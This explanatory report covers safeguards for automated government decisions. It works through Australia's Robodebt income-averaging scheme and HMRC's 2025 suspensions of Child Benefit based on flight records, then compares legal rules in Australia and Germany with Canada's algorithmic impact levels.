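# Designing automated government services: named accountability, escalation and opt-out, reversible errors, and care for unusual cases

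## Automated government decisions and the four safeguards

Governments use software to decide, or help decide, who receives a pension, a visa, a care package or a tax refund. The practice is older than today's AI. Since 2001, Australian social security law has let the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, identified 46 pieces of legislation with similar powers. Most of the software is simple, such as a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in an Act.

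An automated government service can pay people in seconds, but it can also bill them for money they never owed. Four safeguards address that risk: a named official who answers for the system, a quick way to opt out of the software or reach a person who can correct a result, a way for officials to undo errors, and care for people in unusual circumstances.

### Kinds of decision and kinds of software

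An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or in effect settles, under public powers. Decision support is software output, such as a score, flag or summary, that an official weighs before deciding. Australian courts draw a similar line when they reserve the word "decision" for a step that is final or operative and determinative. The distinction is less clear in one use of automation listed by the Attorney-General's Department, where a program analyses the data and recommends an outcome, and an official signs it off after little or no analysis. The official has legally made the decision, but if the official never departs from the recommendation, the software has in effect settled it. The department accepts that automation with this much influence may need the same safeguards as a fully automated decision.

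Different kinds of software also fail in different ways. Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as approving a payment if the applicant's documents show an age over 18. A wrong rule produces wrong results every time, but someone who can read the code can find it. Machine learning works from past cases. In the department's example, a program examines earlier applications for charitable payments and their outcomes to infer whether a new application qualifies. Nobody wrote the resulting rule down, and even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular result.

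AI assistants that talk with citizens may give different answers to two people who ask the same question. Professor Jie Lu told the Senate inquiry behind the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* that generative AI can produce different content from the same input. An assistant that only answers questions makes no legal decision, so a person who does not apply because of a wrong answer has no refusal to appeal against.

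### One case, from data to appeal

Leah, a fictional hotel worker, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. Then the hotel closes and she claims unemployment benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting each time that she has earned nothing. In this example, the benefit is A$700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Because she has no earnings while claiming, she correctly receives the full A$700 each fortnight.

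The problem starts with the data, because the tax office holds only one figure for her year, A$26,000, and no record of which weeks she worked. The benefits agency obtains this figure, and its rule is to divide it by 26 and compare the result with what she reported.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
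| Benefit she received | none | A$700 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | none | A$300 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$400 |

The result is an apparent overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, when the true overpayment is zero. The average is A$1,000 too low for the fortnights when Leah was working, but she received no benefit then, so that error does not reduce the apparent debt. A person who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same A$26,000 on file, so no program could tell that person from Leah using the annual total alone.

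The number in the database becomes a legal decision only when the agency determines that Leah owes a debt. The agency first writes to ask her to explain the difference, which means finding payslips from an employer that no longer exists. If she cannot find them, or never sees the letter, the agency decides that she owes A$5,200 and starts to collect it from her later benefit payments, tax refund or bank account.

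Leah can ask for a review and then go to a tribunal. If the tribunal holds that an annual average proves nothing about a given fortnight, she no longer owes the debt. But the rule stays in the software and keeps producing debts for other people unless someone tells those who control the software about the ruling.

### Robodebt

The figures are fictional, but the Australian government used this procedure from about July 2015 to November 2019, in the scheme Australians know as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the same sequence of averaging, comparing, asking for proof and demanding repayment. The scheme was a fixed set of rules and needed no machine learning. The later Royal Commission called it "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

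According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The debts were unlawful mainly because the government lacked adequate evidence for them. Benefit rates depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy declared a debt decision invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data to assume that someone earned more than they had reported, with no evidence that the person's earnings were likely to have been constant. The declaration does not cover cases where the agency had other evidence, such as proof of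 steady wages. An official who did the same sum on paper would have broken the same law, but automation made it easy to do the sum for hundreds of thousands of people and leave each of them to disprove the result. Joel Townsend, director of Monash Law Clinics, told LSJ, the Law Society Journal, that the system in effect shifted the onus of proof from the benefits agency to the recipient.

In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and said that no new law was needed. Tribunal members rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the department's officers while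 the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other by misleading the Ombudsman, who then cleared the scheme in April 2017. It made no such finding against the four other people it investigated.

The budget package containing Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. By June 2026, the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

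### What is different about the state

If a bank miscalculates a debt, its customers can move to another bank, but Leah cannot move to another unemployment benefit. An agency also acts under statutory powers, so a decision outside those powers may be invalid however well the software runs, and the same administrative law applies whether a person or a program decides. The state can often collect a debt without first proving its claim in court, from people who depend on it for their next payment. In the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 ruling, Justice Murphy wrote of a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between benefit recipients and the government. He concluded from this that the government ought to have made sure it had a legal basis for the debts before raising any.

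Automation also repeats errors. When a caseworker misreads a rule, the mistake affects only that person's cases, and a colleague or supervisor may notice it. The same misreading in code affects every case that meets its conditions, on the same day, with no colleague handling similar cases differently. Australia has a more recent example than Robodebt. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that the government was about to resume some of its most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients, more than two years after it began suspending them over errors in the IT system and failures to implement social security policy.

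### Why governments automate

None of this justifies going back to paper. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, an official advisory body, found that the complexity of modern legislation made errors by human decision-makers likely. Laws change often, different provisions apply to different cases at different times, experienced staff leave, and those who remain work under pressure with limited training. The Attorney-General's Department still relies on that analysis. Software can apply the current version of a rule to everyone, treat identical cases identically and answer some applications almost at once. Getting a correct answer weeks sooner matters a good deal to someone with no money for rent.

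Critics of particular schemes concede much of this. Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), opposed a bill to automate disability-support decisions, but they granted that humans are not always better at deciding and that a calculator is better than longhand for a complicated calculation. They objected to automating discretionary judgments, which have no single right answer.

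Experts disagree about whether software is also less biased than officials. Anton van den Hengel, a professor, told the Parliament of Australia's inquiry that one can measure and correct a machine's bias, which is hard to do with a person. A research centre on automated decision-making replied, in effect, that attempts to control bias in a system's output had not yet proven effective. Both could be right, since measuring a bias is easier than removing it.

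The other motive is to save money, and governments say so openly. Wilson (2026), in *The federal government wants to use AI*, reported that the Australian government hoped to save A$10 billion with AI. Those savings are real only if the decisions are correct. Consistency, too, is useful only if they are. Robodebt treated similar cases alike, and it would have been wrong about Leah in the same way it was wrong about everyone else with uneven work.

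### Where the safeguards act

In Leah's case, the named official matters before anyone writes to her. This official, the system owner, is responsible for how the whole service is designed, changed and run, and would have had to put their name to the claim that dividing a year's pay by 26 is a lawful way to establish a debt. With Robodebt, one department ran the program while another had the legal warning. It took a royal commission and then a corruption investigation with more than 40 witnesses to work out who had known what.

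Escalation means moving a disputed or urgent case to someone with the power to change the result. It helps most between the first letter and the debt, when Leah could show an official the date the hotel closed and have the matter dropped. A call centre whose staff can only read the same A$5,200 off a screen does not offer her escalation, however quickly they answer. Opting out is a separate choice that would let Leah ask for a person to work out her entitlement from her payslips, without first proving an error. This idea also appears in the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

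Once collection has begun, reversibility matters most. Reversal means restoring Leah to the position she would have been in, and doing the same for everyone the rule caught, including people who never appealed. Cancelling the debt is not enough, because she may already have missed her rent. Delay makes reversal much harder. The government undertook to repay what it had wrongly recovered, but according to projections before the Federal Court of Australia in 2026, it will not finish paying compensation for the wider harm until July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

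Care for atypical users should begin when designers choose the data and the rule. An atypical user is someone whose records or circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind, and there may be many such people. Leah is atypical only because she worked for half a year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging in effect assumes stable earnings all year. Many people outside standard full-time work are unlikely to have stable earnings, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. A benefit for people between jobs will have many such claimants.

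The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed automation directly in Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. In the first, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. It also said that where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain in plain language that automation is in use and how it works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In the second, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit the technical workings of automated decisions, as well as their fairness, bias and ease of use.

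These two recommendations would have helped Leah. An outside expert with access to the business rules could have spotted the division by 26 before she opened her letter, and an auditor could have acted on the tribunal rulings. But neither recommendation provides for a named owner, an opt-out or a way to undo errors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme addressed some of these gaps in other recommendations, which called for more face-to-face help for vulnerable people and no debt recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it.

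The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. In July 2026 the legal framework was still in development, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported, and an independent MP introduced her own bill that September. The government's information regulator had meanwhile checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that four disclosed doing so.

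## A case in full: UK child benefit suspensions in 2025

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped the Child Benefit of 23,794 claimants because it had a record of them flying out of the country but no record of a return flight. It inferred that they had probably moved abroad, but about six in ten turned out to be entitled to the money. Robodebt had also relied on a bad inference, in that case from annual pay. The fullest account of what went wrong at HMRC is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

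A family that emigrates without telling HMRC can go on receiving Child Benefit for years. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but once HMRC has approved a claim for a newborn, it may have no contact with the family until the child turns 16. It pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child in 2026-27. HMRC estimated that fraud and error of all kinds cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending on the benefit. It originally estimated the annual loss from people who had left the country at £10 million to £30 million.

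### What flight records miss

HMRC sends the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, each claimant's name, National Insurance number, date of birth and address. The Home Office looks for the same people in Advance Passenger Information, the details that airlines must supply before a flight. It then returns the "matches", meaning the claimants who, according to that data, have been outside the UK for 12 weeks or more.

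Passenger information records an intention to travel, so it can show a departure that never happened. Suppose a family books a flight for 1 March but goes home from the airport because a child falls ill. The booking can stay in the data as a departure. There is no return flight because nobody left, so by 24 May the family appears to have spent 12 weeks abroad. Border records cannot correct the error, since the UK collects no border-control data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals are not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman whose child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. She never boarded the flight, but lost her benefit because of it.

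Records of real journeys could also mislead, because the pilot and the first rollout matched only flights. A parent who flew to France and came home by ferry had an outward record but no return. So did someone who flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove north across the border. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived and was only a starting point for enquiries, and HMRC designed its pilot accordingly.

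### The pilot and its payroll check

The Digital Economy Act, which gave HMRC the legal basis for using the data, requires a pilot. HMRC ran one from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC dropped 79 of them immediately, for example because the claimant had died or no longer received the benefit.

Experienced compliance staff then looked up the remaining claimants in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages. Evidence of a UK job during or after the supposed absence suggested that the person had not moved. Staff had to use judgement because PAYE records also include occupational pensions, which people can receive wherever they live. The check removed 527 people, or 12% of the original matches, before HMRC contacted them or changed their payments. It could not help self-employed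 people, whom PAYE does not cover.

HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, immediately suspending payment in each case and asking for evidence of UK residence. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments and that the full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent. The Treasury and Cabinet Office usually expect at least £3.

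However, HMRC also ended the claims of people who did not reply, so the "ineligible" group includes them as well as people proven to be ineligible. Someone who has emigrated has little reason to answer, so a missing reply is fair evidence that the claimant has left the UK. But parents who missed the letter or gave up on the paperwork were also counted as ineligible.

### What changed before the rollout

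HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with tax credits officers, who knew compliance work. When their arrival was delayed, it used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had been suspended. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided this at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC told the National Audit Office that these staff had felt empowered to make such decisions at working level.

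At the same workshop, HMRC lengthened the letter for anyone who had flown to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some people who move to Europe keep their entitlement under the Brexit Withdrawal Agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to confirm those claims. But HMRC sent the longer letter to every claimant who had flown to these countries, including British families back from a fortnight in Spain. It had 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with 14 questions on the pilot form. HMRC did not test the letter or consult its own customer service specialists. It believes that most claimants in the rollout received the longer letter, but cannot give a number.

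HMRC also asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a doctor as evidence, but a family that cancelled its trip has no return ticket to copy.

Another change was accidental. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout data went back five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched looked much the same as before. The wider window brought in old holidays and claims for children born after the supposed absence. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reported that Sharna Vincent's family had booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter arrived on 15 October 2025, so a 12-month window would not have included that booking.

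No single official had to approve any of this. The UK civil service normally appoints a Senior Responsible Owner to answer for a programme, much like the system owner that Leah's case called for, but HMRC had not appointed one for this scheme. Its internal auditors found in December 2025 that it also had no forum responsible for approving the move from pilot to normal operation, and that nobody had formally assessed the risk of dropping the early payroll check. HMRC had assessed the scheme's effect on equality, and expected eligible people to face a "small additional administrational burden".

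A cross-government board outside HMRC reviewed the scheme. The board checks whether data sharing under the Act is lawful and proportionate. HMRC presented the pilot results to it in April 2025, agreed the changes in May, and asked in June to make the scheme permanent without mentioning the changes. The board recommended a wider rollout based on a 61% success rate from a process that HMRC had already decided to alter. Its rules did not require HMRC to report changes that would apply after the pilot, and HMRC regarded the payroll check as an internal matter. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes.

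### Suspension before contact

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not automate these decisions, because a member of staff opened each enquiry, suspended the payment and later weighed the evidence. That is accurate, but officials had little to consider except the match when they suspended a payment, so the match in effect determined the suspension. With the payroll check gone, the early checks removed only claimants who had died, no longer received the benefit, already faced another enquiry or worked abroad for the Crown. None of these checks tested whether an ordinary parent was in the UK.

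Families learned of the enquiry from a letter telling them that their payments had stopped. HMRC said this followed its practice in similar small-scale checks, and the pilot's high rate of ineligible claims seemed to confirm the approach. An internal report obtained by The Detail also justified suspension as "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". Suspension probably did prompt them, but it also made families bear the cost of a weak match. At 2026-27 rates, a family with two children would lose £44.95 a week.

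HMRC opened 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August and several thousand a week by October. Calls from the affected claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. By then HMRC had realised something was wrong, but it still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, the highest weekly total, before stopping at the end of the month. Complaints about Child Benefit had not increased. People whose money has stopped call to get it back and may never file a complaint, so officials could not have spotted the problem from the complaint figures.

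Northern Ireland had the worst results. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a September 2026 letter that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there were eligible. So 90% were false flags (cases that software marks as suspect but that turn out to be in order), compared with 61% across the whole rollout. The gaps in travel data for the island of Ireland were already documented.

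Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, suggested at the hearing recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026) that the pilot had included too few Northern Ireland cases, probably about 140, to reveal the problem. This explanation is not wholly convincing, because if around nine in ten of those 140 had been eligible, anyone who counted them separately would have seen the contrast with the rest of the pilot. However, the early payroll check may have hidden the problem by clearing employed people before an enquiry began.

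### How many were eligible

To compare the two stages, the National Audit Office started from the matches HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed. The figures are as of April 2026.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
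| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, the 8,829 eligible claimants and the 5,327 cleared by payroll records add up to 14,156, or 59%. The National Audit Office's press release said that HMRC had suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. That figure seems to leave out the 5,327, whose payments HMRC had also stopped.

The pilot's 61% and the rollout's 38% are not directly comparable, because the pilot excluded people with UK jobs before HMRC opened an enquiry, while the rollout counted them. Removing these 5,327 cases from the rollout leaves 18,467, of which 49% were ineligible. That roughly halves the gap, and the rest has several possible causes. From late October HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. HMRC thinks this explains the difference, and the National Audit Office agrees that it probably lowered the standard of proof.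 The payroll check was also simpler in the rollout and favoured the claimant. The five-year window may also have added weaker matches. These totals don't show how much of the fall came from worse targeting and how much from easier proof.

Much higher figures for eligible claimants had circulated during the winter. The second column below shows the figures HMRC gave the Treasury Committee or MPs. Marks later supplied the restated figures.

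| End of month | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, restated | Ineligible, restated | Open, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 (15%) | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 (71%) | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 | | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

Part of the discrepancy came from a recording error. HMRC had included cases that its staff assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises a letter Marks sent in March. The restated total for December is about 4,200 lower. The same review revised the count of Northern Ireland claimants from 346 to about 800.

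The confirmed ineligibility rate rose partly because eligible parents' cases tend to close first. An eligible parent who needs the money phones within days, while a person who has emigrated does not answer, and HMRC decides the case only after the deadlines have passed. In January, when just under 5% of the rollout had been confirmed as ineligible, the Treasury Committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, called this "a lot of pain to have gone through". Marks answered that 5,600 people had not responded to anything and that the final rate would probably settle between 30% and 50%. The rate was 39% in July, but it was still changing because some people whose claims HMRC had ended were winning them back on reconsideration.

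HMRC had made the opposite mistake a little earlier. While the suspensions were in force, it said in a statement carried by Revenuebenefits that it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly". The Detail reported that in mid-November HMRC officials still told the Cabinet Office to expect about 64% of cases to be ineligible.

### Repair and relaunch

HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. It trained the temporary staff to run a simplified payroll check on the open cases, and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. A dedicated team took calls and could confirm eligibility over the phone. HMRC apologised to claimants, gave them four more weeks to reply, and backdated payments for those it found eligible. By February 2026 it had handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout.

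It had completed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. The remaining 7%, roughly 1,000 families, still had open cases two months after the last suspensions. The number is nearer 1,600 on Marks's later figures, which include people cleared on reconsideration. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took, on average, for people to get their payments back after a wrong decision took effect. It had measured compliant claims, non-compliant claims and losses prevented, but had set no targets for claimants' experience. The dates on which HMRC changed its procedures are therefore known, but much less is known about how long parents waited for their money.

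By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. This and the low number of complaints, which HMRC cites as signs that the harm was limited, are weak evidence. The complaint count covers all Child Benefit compliance work, and compensation went only to people who could show financial loss or distress, usually after they had complained. Press reports described families suddenly losing income and being distressed at having to hand over bank statements and medical records. It is unknown how common such experiences were among the about 14,000 eligible families.

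HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check restored as the first step. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month after a suspension before it makes a decision. The matching includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and HMRC excludes children born after the absence and Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. Every claimant now gets the same six-page form first, and HMRC sends the 70-question form only to people whose answers suggest they may have rights under the Withdrawal Agreement. HMRC capped new enquiries at 50 a week, then 100 from late April, and a separate team checked how every case was handled.

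Marks reported almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July. The weekly caps would have allowed fewer than half as many, so HMRC must have raised the volume sharply over the summer. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by then were ineligible, which Marks contrasted with 39% in the first rollout. The result is encouraging for the new checks, but more than four in five cases were still open, and early rates can change considerably, as they did in the first rollout.

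### The case for continuing

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. The estimate covers about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 per claim. That is more than two and a half years of payments to a family with two children, so HMRC evidently counted several years of payments for many claims. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year. Even so, it found over 9,000 people receiving a benefit it judged they were not entitled to, and its older methods had not reliably identified people who left the UK without telling it.

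The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should not let the experience deter it from trying new methods. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, took a similar view in Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. He praised the pilot but called the rollout "poorly managed" and deeply distressing for the families whose payments were wrongly suspended. His committee opened an inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), and invited written evidence until 3 July.

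In his September letter, Marks accepted all the National Audit Office's recommendations and said HMRC had moved the scheme into normal operation. He also expected the savings to fall short of the £350 million the government had forecast over five years. To make up some of the difference, HMRC and the Home Office were considering searching a longer period for absences, which had previously been done by mistake. Marks said the change would include safeguards against opening enquiries into absences that predate the claim and against investigating the same person twice for the same trip.

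## Choosing which decisions to automate, and how far

HMRC's software could detect that a return flight was missing, but not where a family lived. A team that wants to automate such a decision should first ask whether the law lets software make it, and then whether the law calls for discretion or judgment, because either answer can end the project. If neither does, the team should ask how bad a wrong result would be, whether officials could undo it, and how many people will not fit the rule. Those answers determine how much the software may do without a person.

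### Legal authority

Statutes usually give powers to a minister or an official, not to a computer program. In Australia, a system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, which advises agencies on instructing the drafters of new laws. A program that only allocates a department's correspondence does not need this authority.

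Australia grants this authority one Act at a time, and the 46 pieces of legislation that the Attorney-General's Department counted vary widely. Some provisions only authorise the use of a computer program. Recent ones tend to add safeguards, and the department cites a 2024 law on a register of text-message sender names as an example of a fuller set. The protection people get therefore depends partly on which Act covers their case and when Parliament passed it.

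Germany's general rule, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, has been in force since 2017. It allows a fully automated administrative act only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose the outcome. It has a margin of judgment when it must apply an open term, such as "suitable", and the courts largely leave the assessment to it. A separate code for social benefits has a looser test, which lets software decide unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Under both laws, an authority that automates must consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated process would miss.

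### Discretion and judgment

The Australian drafting guidance lists decisions that call for judgment, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person, has made reasonable efforts, or should receive a licence. Software that applies fixed criteria to these decisions may unlawfully narrow (lawyers say "fetter") a discretion that Parliament meant officials to use case by case.

A decision that involves no discretion can still be unsafe to automate. Robodebt might have passed a test for discretion alone, because benefit rates follow a formula and the failure was in the evidence the government fed into it.

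Australia's current dispute concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability. A 2026 bill would let the head of the agency that runs it automate payments, the preparation of support plans, and other areas that the minister specifies. The software could make "evaluative determinations", which the bill's explanatory memorandum defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, according to iTnews. Many statutes require an official to form a state of mind, such as being "satisfied" that a person needs a service.

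The government wants to slow the growth of the National Disability Insurance Scheme and gain more power to monitor payments. It has spoken of automating "low-value, routine claims" that meet clearly defined criteria. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's submission, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Anderson, 2026), lists the bill's safeguards for evaluative decisions. The minister must be satisfied that automation is appropriate, and the agency's head must write a standard operating procedure and consider factors such as lawfulness. The head can also personally replace an automated decision that is "not correct or preferable".

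Santow and Sacher objected in their UTS article that the bill goes far beyond routine claims. It would let software determine a person's support needs, and let the minister or agency head of the day decide what the required guidance contains. It would also remove the ordinary internal review, in which a more senior officer reconsiders the case, and rely on the agency head to step in when they see fit. They wrote that governments use a similar override in immigration only in highly exceptional circumstances.

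Ombudsman Anderson took a middle position, welcoming the safeguards but warning that legislation cannot guarantee fair administration and that a power to correct errors does not excuse an agency from running a lawful system. The Ombudsman's guide advises against automation that would break administrative law, privacy or human rights requirements, compromise accuracy, or significantly undermine public confidence.

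The critics are right that the bill's powers are much wider than its stated purpose. The government could reply that even a small, routine claim can depend on an open phrase such as "reasonable and necessary", so a ban on automating evaluative decisions would rule out easy cases too. But a law could avoid this problem by letting software approve such claims and reserving refusals and reductions for officials. Parliament was debating the bill in mid-June 2026, and it was still a bill when iTnews described it in July.

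### Canada's impact scale

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, sets out a formal method for judging how bad a wrong result would be and whether officials could undo it. It covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one, so under Canadian rules HMRC could not have avoided an assessment by pointing out that a staff member suspended each payment.

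Each system gets one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact on people's rights, health or finances, and the effects are usually reversible and brief. At Level II, the effects are moderate, likely reversible and short-term. Level III covers high impacts that are ongoing and can be difficult to reverse, and Level IV covers very high impacts that are irreversible and perpetual. The 2023 text attached these requirements to the levels:

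| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may make the final decision | Software | Software | A human | A human |
| Expert review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice that software is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details | Notice and published details |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
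| Special approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen the accountability of senior officials and improve testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the rule that a human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV. It proposed that humans be able to override the software at every level, and that the senior official in charge of the programme approve even Level I and II systems.

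A department determines its level by completing a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of design and again before launch. It must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. Under this rule, HMRC would at least have had reason to consider a new assessment when it decided to drop the early payroll check and send a longer letter.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, questions about impact up to 52, and questions about the project, system, algorithm and type of decision up to 62. A score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

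Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II, so a human no longer has to make the final decision.

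Reversibility and duration are only two of the 20 impact questions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists four answers for each, from "reversible" to "irreversible" and from brief effects to perpetual ones. A department that scored the maximum on every impact question, plus all 8 points for the type of decision, would have 60 points, which is 36%, or Level II. It would need about 25 more points from the data, the algorithm or elsewhere before the directive required a human decision. Most grave decisions would get some of those points, since they use personal data and often affect disadvantaged groups, but a simple rule applied to tidy records might not get enough to require a human decision.

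The tool also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a system looks safer when the department knows less about it. A careful department would compare its score with the written description of each level and follow whichever is stricter.

### People the rule does not fit

A rule for stopping payments can be right about nearly all recipients and still be wrong about most of those whose payments it stops. HMRC wrongly suspended only about 0.2% of all families receiving Child Benefit, but these families were 59% of those whose payments it stopped. The 59% figure is the one that matters when a department decides whether software should stop payments.

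The Canadian questionnaire asks whether there are groups to whom the department should not apply the system, and how serious it would be to wrongly include or overlook someone. A department can answer both questions before launch by running the rule on old cases and having officials check a sample of the people it would have affected. If the people the rule doesn't fit share a feature that appears in the records, the department can exclude them from the automated process, as HMRC eventually did with Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland. If nothing in the records distinguishes them, as with Leah's annual income, the department should not use the rule to decide anyone's case.

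### Three decisions on the scale

The directive does not apply to city parking offices or to other countries' benefit programs, but its descriptions are useful for comparing decisions anywhere. The levels below are based on those descriptions, not on a full questionnaire.

| | Renewing a parking permit | Suspending a benefit someone lives on | Refusing a protection visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment needed | Little: address, vehicle and fee | Some: whether the evidence justifies stopping payment | A great deal: whether a fear of persecution is well founded |
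| Harm if wrong | A fine or a longer walk | Missed rent, debt, hunger | Return to a country where the person may face persecution |
| Can officials undo it? | Yes, with a refund | The payment, but perhaps not an eviction | Often not |
| Likely duration | Days | Months or longer | Possibly permanent |
| Level | I | III | IV |
| Final decision | Software | A human | A human |

Software can renew parking permits by itself, provided the office has legal authority to automate renewals and can cancel any fines that result from a mistake. A few residents, such as someone whose disability makes a distant space useless, will still need an official to decide their case.

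The benefit suspension is the hardest to place. Level III seems right for a benefit that people live on, because a claimant may be unable to pay rent while payments are stopped. An official who considers only the money might call the suspension "likely reversible" and choose Level II, since the agency can backdate the payment, though that level might suit a supplement paid to a well-off family. Other uses of software within the same benefit could be lower still. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that manages employment insurance workload list no requirement for staff training, continuity planning or special approval, which corresponds to Level I.

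At Level III, an official must decide whether to suspend. This protects claimants only if the official has evidence to weigh and the power to disagree, as HMRC's suspensions showed.

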